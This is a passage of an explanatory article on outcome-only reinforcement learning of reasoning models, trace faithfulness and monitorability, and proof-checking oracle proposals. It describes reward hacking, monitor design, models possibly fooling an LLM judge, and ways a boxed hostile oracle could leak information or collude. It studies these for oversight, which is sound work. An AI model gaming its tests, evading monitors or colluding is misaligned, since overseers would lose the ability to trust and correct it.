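# Outcome-only checking and the unverified reasoning trace in reasoning models

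## What is a reasoning trace, and what does training check?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers a question. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), and the answer that follows it is called the final answer. Developers train these models largely by having a program compare the final answer with one already known to be correct. This process doesn't check the trace, which can run to thousands of words. Earlier proposals for safe question-answering AI instead expected the system to provide a full derivation, which a proof checker would verify line by line. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the stated rules.

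The answer may therefore be right, and the trace may seem to explain it, but nobody has established that the reasoning holds or that the model used it. How much this matters depends on the details of the training, which are simple enough to follow by hand.

### From a prompting technique to a product of training

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers called weights, and training means changing the weights.

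A model that answers a question directly has to begin the answer with its first token. It often does better if it writes intermediate steps first. Nye and colleagues had tried this with "scratchpads" for intermediate computations, mostly on programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Chain-of-thought prompting became the popular version. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few questions with worked solutions at the top of the prompt, and the model imitated the format. One problem they gave the model was about a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples included worked solutions, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got 9.

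Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Both the content and the position of the steps seemed to matter. When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots instead of the steps, or write the steps after the answer, it did about as well as it did with no steps.

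Chain-of-thought prompting does not change a model's weights. With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI trained the model to reason this way instead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm (training by trial and reward) that taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison suggested thinking of the new models as a specialised extension of chain-of-thought prompting. That seems about right, except that training had built the habit into the weights, so the model no longer needed a prompt for it.

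OpenAI hid o1's raw trace and showed users a model-written summary. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's interface can return the raw trace, a summary or neither, while OpenAI's returns only summaries. The "thinking" that a user reads in a chat window is therefore often a different text from the trace, and questions about the trace concern the raw version.

OpenAI's announcement also left out how the reward worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its own method in January 2025 with the model DeepSeek-R1, and most public knowledge of the subject starts with that publication.

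### How the training works, step by step

The standard name for the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): an automatic check of the result supplies the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use it successfully. He illustrates it with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", to which the answer is 77. One round of training on that question goes like this:

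1. The model writes several outputs, each with its own trace and final answer. They differ because the model picks tokens partly at random.
2. A program pulls the final answer out of each output. Usually the model has instructions to put it somewhere easy to find, such as inside a box.
3. The program compares each answer with 77 and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens of the better outputs become more likely and the tokens of the worse ones less likely.

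Then the same thing happens with other questions, and later with the same questions again, sometimes hundreds of times over.

The reward formula is about as short as a formula can be. In the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses, it is:

> reward = 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer, and 0 otherwise

"Equivalent" lets a checker accept 1/2 where the key has 0.5. The trace appears nowhere in the formula.

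For step 4 the algorithm needs to know how much better or worse an output is than the alternatives. DeepSeek's answer, from the earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the others that the model wrote for the same question. The result is the group-relative advantage:

> advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

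Suppose the model writes four outputs to the question about primes. (The outputs are invented, but the arithmetic is what the algorithm would do.)

| What the trace contains | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the eight primes and adds them correctly | 77 | 1 | +1 |
| Counts 1 as a prime, then writes 59 + 19 = 77 | 77 | 1 | +1 |
| Lists the eight primes, adds correctly up to 58, then writes 58 + 19 = 78 | 78 | 0 | −1 |
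| Forgets the prime 2 and adds the rest correctly | 75 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so a correct output gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

The output that counts 1 as a prime has a running total that is one too high. The last addition should then give 78, but the model writes 77, and the two errors cancel. Because 77 is the correct answer, the checker gives full reward. *DeepSeekMath* specifies that, with outcome rewards, every token in an output receives that output's advantage. So the tokens that state that 1 is prime and the tokens of the bad addition all get +1, as if they were correct. The output with a correct list of primes and only one error, in the last step, gets −1 on every token, including the correct ones.

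For each token, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the current weights by its probability when the model wrote the output, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It changes the weights to raise the total across tokens. A cap limits how much a token can gain from one batch, and the usual version adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Every token in an output has the same advantage, so the method doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

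RLVR is unlikely to teach a model that 1 is prime, because across thousands of questions that belief will usually produce wrong answers, and training will discourage it more than it reinforces it. Lambert describes the algorithm as making behaviours more likely when they correlate with correct answers. Errors that lead to wrong answers therefore tend to disappear, but training does not discourage errors that never affect the answer, or the omission of steps the model doesn't need to write down.

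The size of each output's advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If all four outputs are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. If one output in sixteen is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. Such a large advantage is sensible if the correct output came from a good idea, but an output that was correct by luck gets the same +3.9.

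*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a process reward, which scores each reasoning step, so tokens within one output can receive different advantages. With an outcome reward, the trace is ungraded, but training still shapes it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare traces to a network's internal activations, in that training supervises neither directly but optimises both for their contribution to a highly rewarded answer.

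### The published example: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers skipped the usual stage of imitating human-approved examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would discover. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

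The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the response was correct. For mathematics, a rule checked the answer in its specified place, and for programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. The format reward did concern the trace, but it depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. As the paper describes it, a page of nonsense between those tags would earn the same format reward as a proof.

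DeepSeek chose not to use a learned model to grade these tasks because, in its experience, learned graders are prone to reward hacking, where the model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. A rule that compares two numbers gives the model much less to exploit.

In each of the run's 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or roughly 5.3 million outputs in total. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and the model began to go back over its work and try other approaches without having been shown how. The result later passed peer review and was published in *Nature*, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. It is good evidence that checking answers alone can produce a much better problem-solver, but it doesn't show whether the traces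 were good arguments, because the reward did not assess their reasoning.

"Outcome-only" describes DeepSeek-R1, which the company built for general use, much less well than it describes R1-Zero. R1's training added curated examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and a safety grader that scored the whole response, including the trace. The helpfulness grader scored only the final part. For models whose developers publish less, it is often hard to know how well the term fits.

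### Other checks that look only at the outcome

Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name RLVR, recalls that it was first going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The name changed because many tasks have no unique right answer but can still be checked automatically. Programming is the main example. A unit test runs a program on an input and compares the result with the expected one, and a common rule gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Lambert's example is a function for Fibonacci numbers with tests at 0, 1 and 10. A correct function passes, but so would one that returned the right values for those three inputs and wrong values for all the others.

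The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which trains models to repair existing software. Its reward compares the model's solution with a known correct patch. Training can also check the results of an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, by testing whether a booking went through or the software now runs. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the group-relative advantage formula to whole records of mathematical work with tools, and a rule-based verifier gives each record one reward.

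All of these are outcome checks, however elaborate the outcome. An outcome reward doesn't have to be automatic or exact. R1's helpfulness grader was a learned model that made somewhat subjective judgments, but it was still an outcome check because it scored only the final part of the response.

### What a trace can be, besides followed by a correct answer

People who ask whether they can trust a trace may be asking about any of several properties, and a trace can have one without the others.

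A trace is sound if each step follows and no needed step is missing. The trace that counts 1 as a prime is unsound, even though its answer is correct. Real models also produce unsound traces with correct answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a model called LaMDA had reached the correct answer. They found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct and that the other two had reached the answer by coincidence.

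A reasoning trace is causally important if changing or removing it changes the model's answer. For example, if a model can multiply two five-digit numbers only by writing down the partial products, deleting those products makes its answer wrong. But if it writes a paragraph about French history before naming the capital of France, it will still answer Paris with the paragraph removed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can write reasoning that is easy to check but has no causal link to its answer, and that an answer can depend heavily on reasoning that is vague or skips key steps.

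A faithful trace reports what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose a user adds "I think it's B" to a multiple-choice chemistry question, and the model picks B because of the remark. Its trace argues for B from electron counts and never mentions the user. If B happens to be right, the argument may be sound, but the trace is still unfaithful. A trace that amounts to "no idea, guessing C" contains no sound argument, yet it may be completely faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithfulness, found that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to test. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that measuring it directly would require reading the model's internal computation as a reasoning process, which nobody can do well enough yet.

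Legible is the least demanding of the four and means that a human or another model can read and follow the trace. Emmons and colleagues say that a trace can be legible even if the reasoning is confused or goes down wrong paths. The faulty sum of primes is therefore fully legible, while a flawless derivation in a private code is not.

Readers can easily infer one of these properties from another, and legibility probably misleads them most, because a fluent, orderly trace seems to have the other three.

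Much of the safety research on traces now aims at a fifth property, monitorability, which belongs to the model rather than to a single trace. A model is monitorable if an observer can predict relevant properties of its behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a test, from what the observer can see, mainly the trace. The observer, or monitor, is usually another AI model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed three kinds of evaluation, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of its tests. In each test, the monitor receives the trace and some context about the task, but not the final answer. Some tests ask whether the monitor can detect an outside influence on the response, others whether it can identify the steps the model took (which theorems it applied, for instance), and others whether it can predict some property of the response. The last kind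 is scored by multiplying the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, then taking the square root, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

A trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. Researchers at OpenAI give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not fully faithful because it omits part of the computation, but any monitor that can compute 2 × 2 can still follow it without loss. Soundness matters even less for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in a test often write things like "Let's hack" in their traces, and a monitor can act on that whether or not the plan that follows makes sense.

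Monitorability demands more in another respect, because it also depends on the monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's internal computation to the trace to an outside monitor, with separate limits at each link. A trace could describe the computation perfectly and still be useless to a monitor too weak to understand it.

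## What would a proof-emitting oracle have let people check?

A proof checker can tell valid formal proofs from invalid ones, whoever wrote them. It is otherwise about the weakest monitor anyone could build, since it can't judge whether a theorem matters or an argument is clever. Some early writers on AI risk wanted to use a proof checker to build a safe oracle (an AI that only answers questions). They assumed that the AI might be far more capable than its owners and hostile to them. The owners would confine it, put their question in a formal language, and accept an answer only if it came with a proof that a small trusted program had checked.

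Yudkowsky introduces the idea through a dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safe. Bob replies that if the builders get its goals wrong, it may start pursuing something else, so it is only as safe as their ability to give it the goal of answering questions and nothing more. That goal is hard to define. The dialogue ends with an oracle that produces only proofs from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of modern mathematics. People could rely on a proof from this oracle even if its builders had gotten its goals wrong.

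In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Christiano (2010) proposed confining the AI by running it under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple program, the arbiter, would check the AI's output in encrypted form, and the AI's owners would decrypt the output only if it passed.

### A proof of one small fact

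Suppose someone asks an oracle whether 589 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The oracle replies "19 × 31". Anyone can multiply these two smaller numbers and get 589, which proves that it is composite. If the oracle had replied "17 × 35", the check would have failed, because the product is 595. The person checking doesn't need to know the oracle's motives or whether it understands arithmetic.

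In an outcome check on the same question, a program compares the system's "yes" with the "yes" in an answer key. A system that said "yes" for every odd number above 500 would pass the check on 589, even though it would be wrong about 587, which is prime.

Formal proofs extend the multiplication trick to the rest of mathematics. Each line is either an axiom, which the checker takes as given, or follows from earlier lines. A proof that 589 is composite would show that 19 and 31 are smaller than 589 and that their product is 589, so 589 meets the definition of a composite number.

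Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. A blind search for a proof 100 binary digits long might have to try most of the 2^100 possible strings, or about 10^30. Checking one candidate takes a number of steps roughly proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a 300-line Python verifier for the proof language Metamath that can check any proof in standard set theory. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, also gives 300 lines as the size of the program people would need.

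### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists had used this asymmetry in the 1990s to run programs from strangers. A kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs run faster inside it, but a faulty or malicious one there can damage everything else on the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code, which works like this:

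1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy that sets out, for example, which parts of memory a visiting program may read or change.
2. The program's author, whom nobody trusts, writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel derives from the program's instructions the logical statement that has to hold if the program is safe, and checks that the proof establishes this statement.
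4. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the program without checking it again.

The third step prevents the author from sending a valid proof of a different statement. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. If the program tests the tag before writing, its author can prove that every write is allowed. If it skips the test, the statement the kernel derives will include a claim the author can't prove.

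Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, short programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and needed checking only once, and the filters ran faster than those made safe by the other methods Necula and Lee tested. If somebody alters the program or the proof in transit, the check normally fails, and if it passes, the altered program is still safe. Necula writes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even a naive version of the checker's rules fits in a couple of pages of code.

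A patent on the method, *Safe to execute verification of software*, lists as an advantage that the recipient need not know who produced the code or how. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same reasoning to advanced AI. They want hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they comply with the rules, and they argue that such a proof is equally good whether or not the AI that wrote it shares human goals. Producing the proofs was the hard part for Necula and Lee, who could automate it for their small filters but not in general. In the oracle proposals, the AI produces the proofs.

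### What people would still have to trust

People would first have to trust the checker. Commenters argued about this at length under a second post by Christiano, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). One asked when anyone had last released an important piece of software, called it secure, and been right. The reply was that a checker is tiny. After some correction, the estimate on that side was about one error per 10,000 lines of very good code, which would give a 300-line checker roughly a 3% chance of containing an error.

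That figure probably understates the risk. Error rates describe software in ordinary use, whereas a hostile AI would look for an input that triggers an error. The 300 lines also depend on the programming language, operating system and processor underneath them. A commenter on the first post suggested using several checkers, reasoning that if each of two has a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 25%. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know the flaws were independent.

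Someone in the thread also objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure checker impossible. This confuses checking proofs with finding them. Gödel showed that in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so a program that searches for proofs will sometimes fail. A checker only has to examine the proof it is given. As Christiano replied, Gödel's argument itself assumes that a program can check proofs correctly.

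The axioms matter as much as the checker, because a checker accepts whatever follows from them. If they contradict each other, even false statements have proofs. Christiano was confident that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and wrote, "I am OK risking the universe on that assertion." Axioms about physical things deserve less confidence. Necula and Lee's proofs use a simplified processor model that omits the cache, timing and interrupts, so they guarantee nothing about behaviour that depends on those.

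Finally, the formal question has to match what people meant to ask. Suppose someone defines a composite number as "a product of two whole numbers" and forgets to require that both be smaller than the number itself. The oracle can then prove that 587 is composite, because 1 × 587 = 587. The proof, checker and axioms are all sound, but the answer is wrong under the usual definition, because 587 is prime. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions. That help would have to be checked some other way, since a proof can't show that a specification is complete.

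### Taking away the oracle's choice

An oracle that must send a correct proof can still choose which one to send. Asked to show that 30 is composite, it could send 2 × 15, 3 × 10 or 5 × 6. A long theorem has a vast number of valid proofs, and a hostile AI could choose among them for its own reasons. In his second post, Christiano therefore proposed that the filter withhold the proof and report only whether it had received a valid one.

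One bit at a time, the owners could still recover an answer. For 589, they could ask for a factor within a given range and narrow the range. (The smaller factor can't be more than 24, because 25 × 25 is already 625.)

| Factor requested | Filter's report |
| --- | --- |
| From 2 to 24 | Yes |
| From 2 to 12 | No |
| From 2 to 18 | No |
| From 2 to 21 | Yes |
| From 2 to 19 | Yes |

The smallest factor must be 19, and the oracle did not choose it. For a general proof, the owners would first find the shortest length at which the oracle could succeed, then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue digit by digit. Christiano estimated that a more efficient method would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

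People could check a "yes", which requires a valid proof, but not a "no", which the oracle can produce by withholding one. Christiano planned to prevent this by using a fresh AI for each question and rewarding it for every "yes". Commenters objected that the AIs might accept the penalty for a "no" if they expected to gain more by acting together. He later agreed and added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

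Interactive proofs let people check some of those negative answers. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that their colours differ. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. So if he answers correctly twenty times in a row, she can be confident that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

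In exchanges of this kind, an efficient verifier can make random choices that the prover can't see in advance. Computer scientists have proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. These questions include "Is there no shorter proof than this one?" The owners of an interactive-proof oracle could therefore require it to justify "no" as well as "yes". They could ask for the first valid proof in a fixed order, which leaves only one acceptable reply.

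This gives overwhelming probability rather than certainty, and the prover may need far more computing power to carry out the exchange than to find the answer. The prover can also refuse to take part.

### Objections to the whole idea

Most questions people care about aren't stated in a formal language. Christiano's original example was to have the boxed AI design a friendly AI, meaning one that would act in humanity's interests, and prove that the design was friendly. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people were very unlikely to reach a point where they could verify the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence but couldn't build a friendly one themselves. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof, since people would need only a language in which to state friendliness, not the ability to find the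 proof. But he conceded that stating it might be as hard as the original problem.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer that we can start with easier specifications, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials or that a cryptographic protocol keeps data secret. These proofs would be valuable, though even the first specification is less simple than it looks, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. This approach works for a useful range of problems in mathematics and software, but it helps little with questions like whether a policy is wise or a medicine is worth its side effects, where most of the difficulty is in deciding what to prove.

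A true answer can also do harm. A proof that a molecule binds to a certain protein doesn't show what else the molecule does. Removing the oracle's choice among correct answers prevents it from seeking out the dangerous ones, which helps if they are few but not if a typical correct answer is dangerous. Christiano acknowledged this with the example of cancer cures, nearly all of which might be lethal to humanity. The owners could add safety to the specification, but then they would have to define safety formally, which raises the previous objection again.

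The oracle can also convey information by declining to answer. If it can answer or decline each of 20 questions, it has about a million possible patterns of response, and its owners will probably let those patterns influence what they ask next. They could fix the list of questions in advance and report every result after the same delay so that timing reveals nothing. But research rarely goes well when nobody can change the next question in light of the last answer. They could also test the oracle on problems they know it can solve, and stop using it if it declines them. That would catch crude withholding, but on an unsolved problem they couldn't tell whether the oracle was refusing to answer or unable to.

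These objections leave the proof itself untouched. They limit which questions an oracle could safely help with, and that range looks narrow.

### Checking in training and checking in use

An answer key exists only for questions that somebody has already solved. RLVR can use one to reward correct answers and so improve the model for later questions, but a user who asks a question nobody has answered has no key to check against. If a model gets 95% of its test questions right, a user with a similar new question has reason to be fairly confident in the answer, but can't tell whether it is one of the 5% that are wrong. A proof lets the user verify that particular answer when they receive it.

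For some questions the two checks coincide. If the question is "Find a factor of 589", the answer 19 needs no separate proof, because anyone can divide 589 by 19 and find no remainder. Software tests fall in between, because a user can run them on a new program, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A proof checker can also supply the reward in RLVR, as it does for some current models that write formal proofs, so the important distinction is whether the check needs the correct answer beforehand.

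### Search and justification

The oracle proposals would have let people check a complete justification for the answer, but not the thinking that found it. Under Christiano's encryption, nobody could even have looked at that thinking. It is therefore only half right to describe the proposals as plans to check an AI's reasoning, or to conclude that reasoning models have lost something the oracle would have had.

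An oracle could find the factors of 589 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on until it reached 19. It could use the fact that 589 is 625 − 36, or 25² − 6², which equals (25 − 6) × (25 + 6). It could also look the number up in a table, or guess. In every case it would send the same proof, 19 × 31, and the multiplication would give 589. The proof shows that 589 is composite, but not which method the oracle used or why it answered.

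A reasoning model's trace mixes search with proof. On the same question it might try 7 and get a remainder of 1, try 13 and get a remainder of 4, raise the possibility that the number is prime, find the difference of squares, and then multiply 19 by 31 to make sure. Only the multiplication is needed to justify the answer. The rest is search, and a failed attempt in a search isn't an error the way a false line in a proof is. A checker that required every line to make progress would therefore reject good work. Checking only the final multiplication would confirm the answer but leave nearly all of the trace unchecked.

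Someone who only wants to know whether 589 is composite can ignore the search, but it may be the most informative part for someone who wants to know what the system is doing. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flawed tests wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. That remark is about how to get a result, so it would not belong in a proof that the result is correct. An oracle's owners would never have seen such a line, because only the proof, or a single bit about it, could leave the box.

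## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning is sound?

A correct answer is evidence of sound reasoning, but the evidence is weaker when unsound reasoning could easily have reached the same answer. A model that guesses at random whether 589 is composite will be right half the time. If it has to name the smallest prime factor, it is much less likely to guess 19. Outcome-only training gives a correct answer to either question a reward of 1, so it reinforces the traces that tend to precede correct answers, including some unsound ones.

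### How unsound reasoning reaches a right answer

The simplest way to reach a correct answer without sound reasoning is a lucky guess. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Some experiments allow 1,024 attempts per question, which would give a model that guesses blindly about a 64% chance of being right at least once. Real models should do better than that, because they can often estimate the answer's size.

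Errors can also cancel, as they did in the invented sum of primes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. A 2024 AIME question concerns four points A, B, C and D on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1, which form a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus, and the answer is 480. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, began by wrongly stating that the rhombus must be a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. But it then gave a point the wrong coordinates, which happened to halve its result to 480.

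A model can also notice a pattern in small cases and assume that it continues. The sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so a model might guess that the first ten add up to 100. That is correct, but the four cases don't prove it. The same kind of guess can fail. If you join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The pattern suggests 32 regions for six points, but the maximum is 31. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, found that reasoning models often claimed that a pattern from small cases held in general, without proving it. They point out that this may work well enough on problems that ask only for a number.

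Sometimes a model reaches the correct answer by using a published result instead of working it out. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a preliminary analysis suggesting that the model solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, which let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Using a published theorem is sound, but a model may also misremember the theorem or cite one that doesn't exist. Petrov and colleagues list citing nonexistent theorems among the most frequent mistakes of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the final answer is right anyway, it earns full reward.

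### Why the reward still favours sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues make the best case that outcome rewards still improve reasoning. Their main assumption, the "Logic Prior", is that sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. This is hard to deny in mathematics, where a complete and correct derivation leads to the right answer unless the model misstates it at the end.

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times. In this invented example, 40 of the reasoning traces are sound. Sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 30% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

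| Traces | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average reward | Difference from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 sound | 36 | 4 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| 60 unsound | 18 | 42 | 0.30 | −0.24 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.5 here, gives sound traces an average group-relative advantage of about +0.72 and unsound ones about −0.48. Training therefore makes sound traces more common, even though the reward depends only on the answers.

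The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound trace, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large group of outputs:

> average advantage of sound traces = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
>
> average advantage of unsound traces = −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, even if sound traces are rare at the start. Wen and colleagues conclude that p keeps rising during training. They also expect the gap between α and β to widen, because training removes some of the faulty patterns that produced right answers by accident.

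However, the theorem is only about averages. Of the 54 outputs that earn a reward, 18 (a third) have unsound traces, and they get the same boost as the others. For a reader, seeing the right answer raises the chance of a sound trace from 40% to 67%, but doesn't guarantee that the trace is sound.

Averages can also hide a bad habit that training encourages. Suppose that 20 of the 60 unsound traces extend a pattern from small cases and are right 80% of the time, while the other 40 are muddled and right 5% of the time. There are still 18 right answers, so the table doesn't change. But the pattern-extending traces now score 0.26 above the mean reward, so training makes them more common along with the sound ones. Training will start to discourage the habit if sound traces spread until the mean reward passes 0.80, but it will never do so if the pattern holds on every training question.

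Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. A base model may have picked up biases or false beliefs that appear in traces with correct answers, and training can then reinforce them. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, though they don't test the idea. An error in the answer key would also break the assumption, since every sound trace on that question would get no reward. The theorem covers only the training questions, so experiments have to show whether the improvement carries over to new ones.

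### Counting only the right answers with sound traces

The experiments grew out of a dispute about a measure called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a question is right. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models did better after RLVR when they had one attempt, but that with many attempts the base model caught up and often overtook them. This suggested that RLVR may have taught no new reasoning and only made the model quicker to find reasoning it already had.

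Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's late successes are accidents. Given the 64% that blind guessing achieves in 1,024 attempts, this is at least plausible. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the trace are correct. If a model writes G outputs and D of them meet both conditions, then:

> CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K outputs from the other G − D) / (ways to choose K outputs from all G)

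Suppose a model writes ten outputs, four have the right answer, and only one of those has a sound trace. Pass@5 is then 1 − 6/252, or about 98%, while CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

Researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had made from it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts reaches the correct answer, and CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The difference was small on two easier sets of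 problems, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions. There was also no improvement at high K in a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces before RLVR on mathematics.

These results depend on how the traces were judged. Reading so many by hand would have been impractical, so Wen and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It checked each trace three times, and they reported results for traces that passed at least one check, at least two, and all three. They also read cases in which the base model had occasionally found the right answer but the judge had rejected every trace, and they agreed with the judge about the critical errors. That is a sensible check for unfair rejections of the base model, but it is less useful for catching the opposite mistake, where the judge passes a polished but faulty trace from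 the trained model. Repeating the check doesn't help much either, because the same judge is likely to miss the same errors each time. Wen and colleagues mention that the trained model may have learned to write traces in which this judge finds no error.

Their most informative result comes from repeating the training and tracking the traces. The share of correct answers with sound traces rose from early in training, as the theorem predicts. After 400 steps, the model was answering most of the fully learned training questions correctly nearly every time, yet for the median question the judge accepted the traces of only about 70% of those correct answers. Because nearly all its answers to these questions were right, the model had little left to learn from them, and the remaining faulty traces no longer lowered its reward.

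It is less clear how bad those faults are. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the base model to imitate traces from different stages of RLVR. Traces from later stages produced better models, even among traces that the judge had marked as incorrect. Some of these were probably useful despite a slip or a missing step, though a proof checker would still reject them.

### A task where guessing doesn't pay

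A mathematical analysis of a much simpler task shows more clearly when outcome rewards produce good reasoning. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a puzzle with two chains of numbers, such as 3→7→1→5 and 2→8→4→6. The model sees the individual links, such as 3→7 and 8→4, in any order, along with a starting number, and has to find the end of that number's chain. If the starting number is 3, the model writes one number after another until it writes 5 or 6, and it gets a reward of 1 if that last number is 5.

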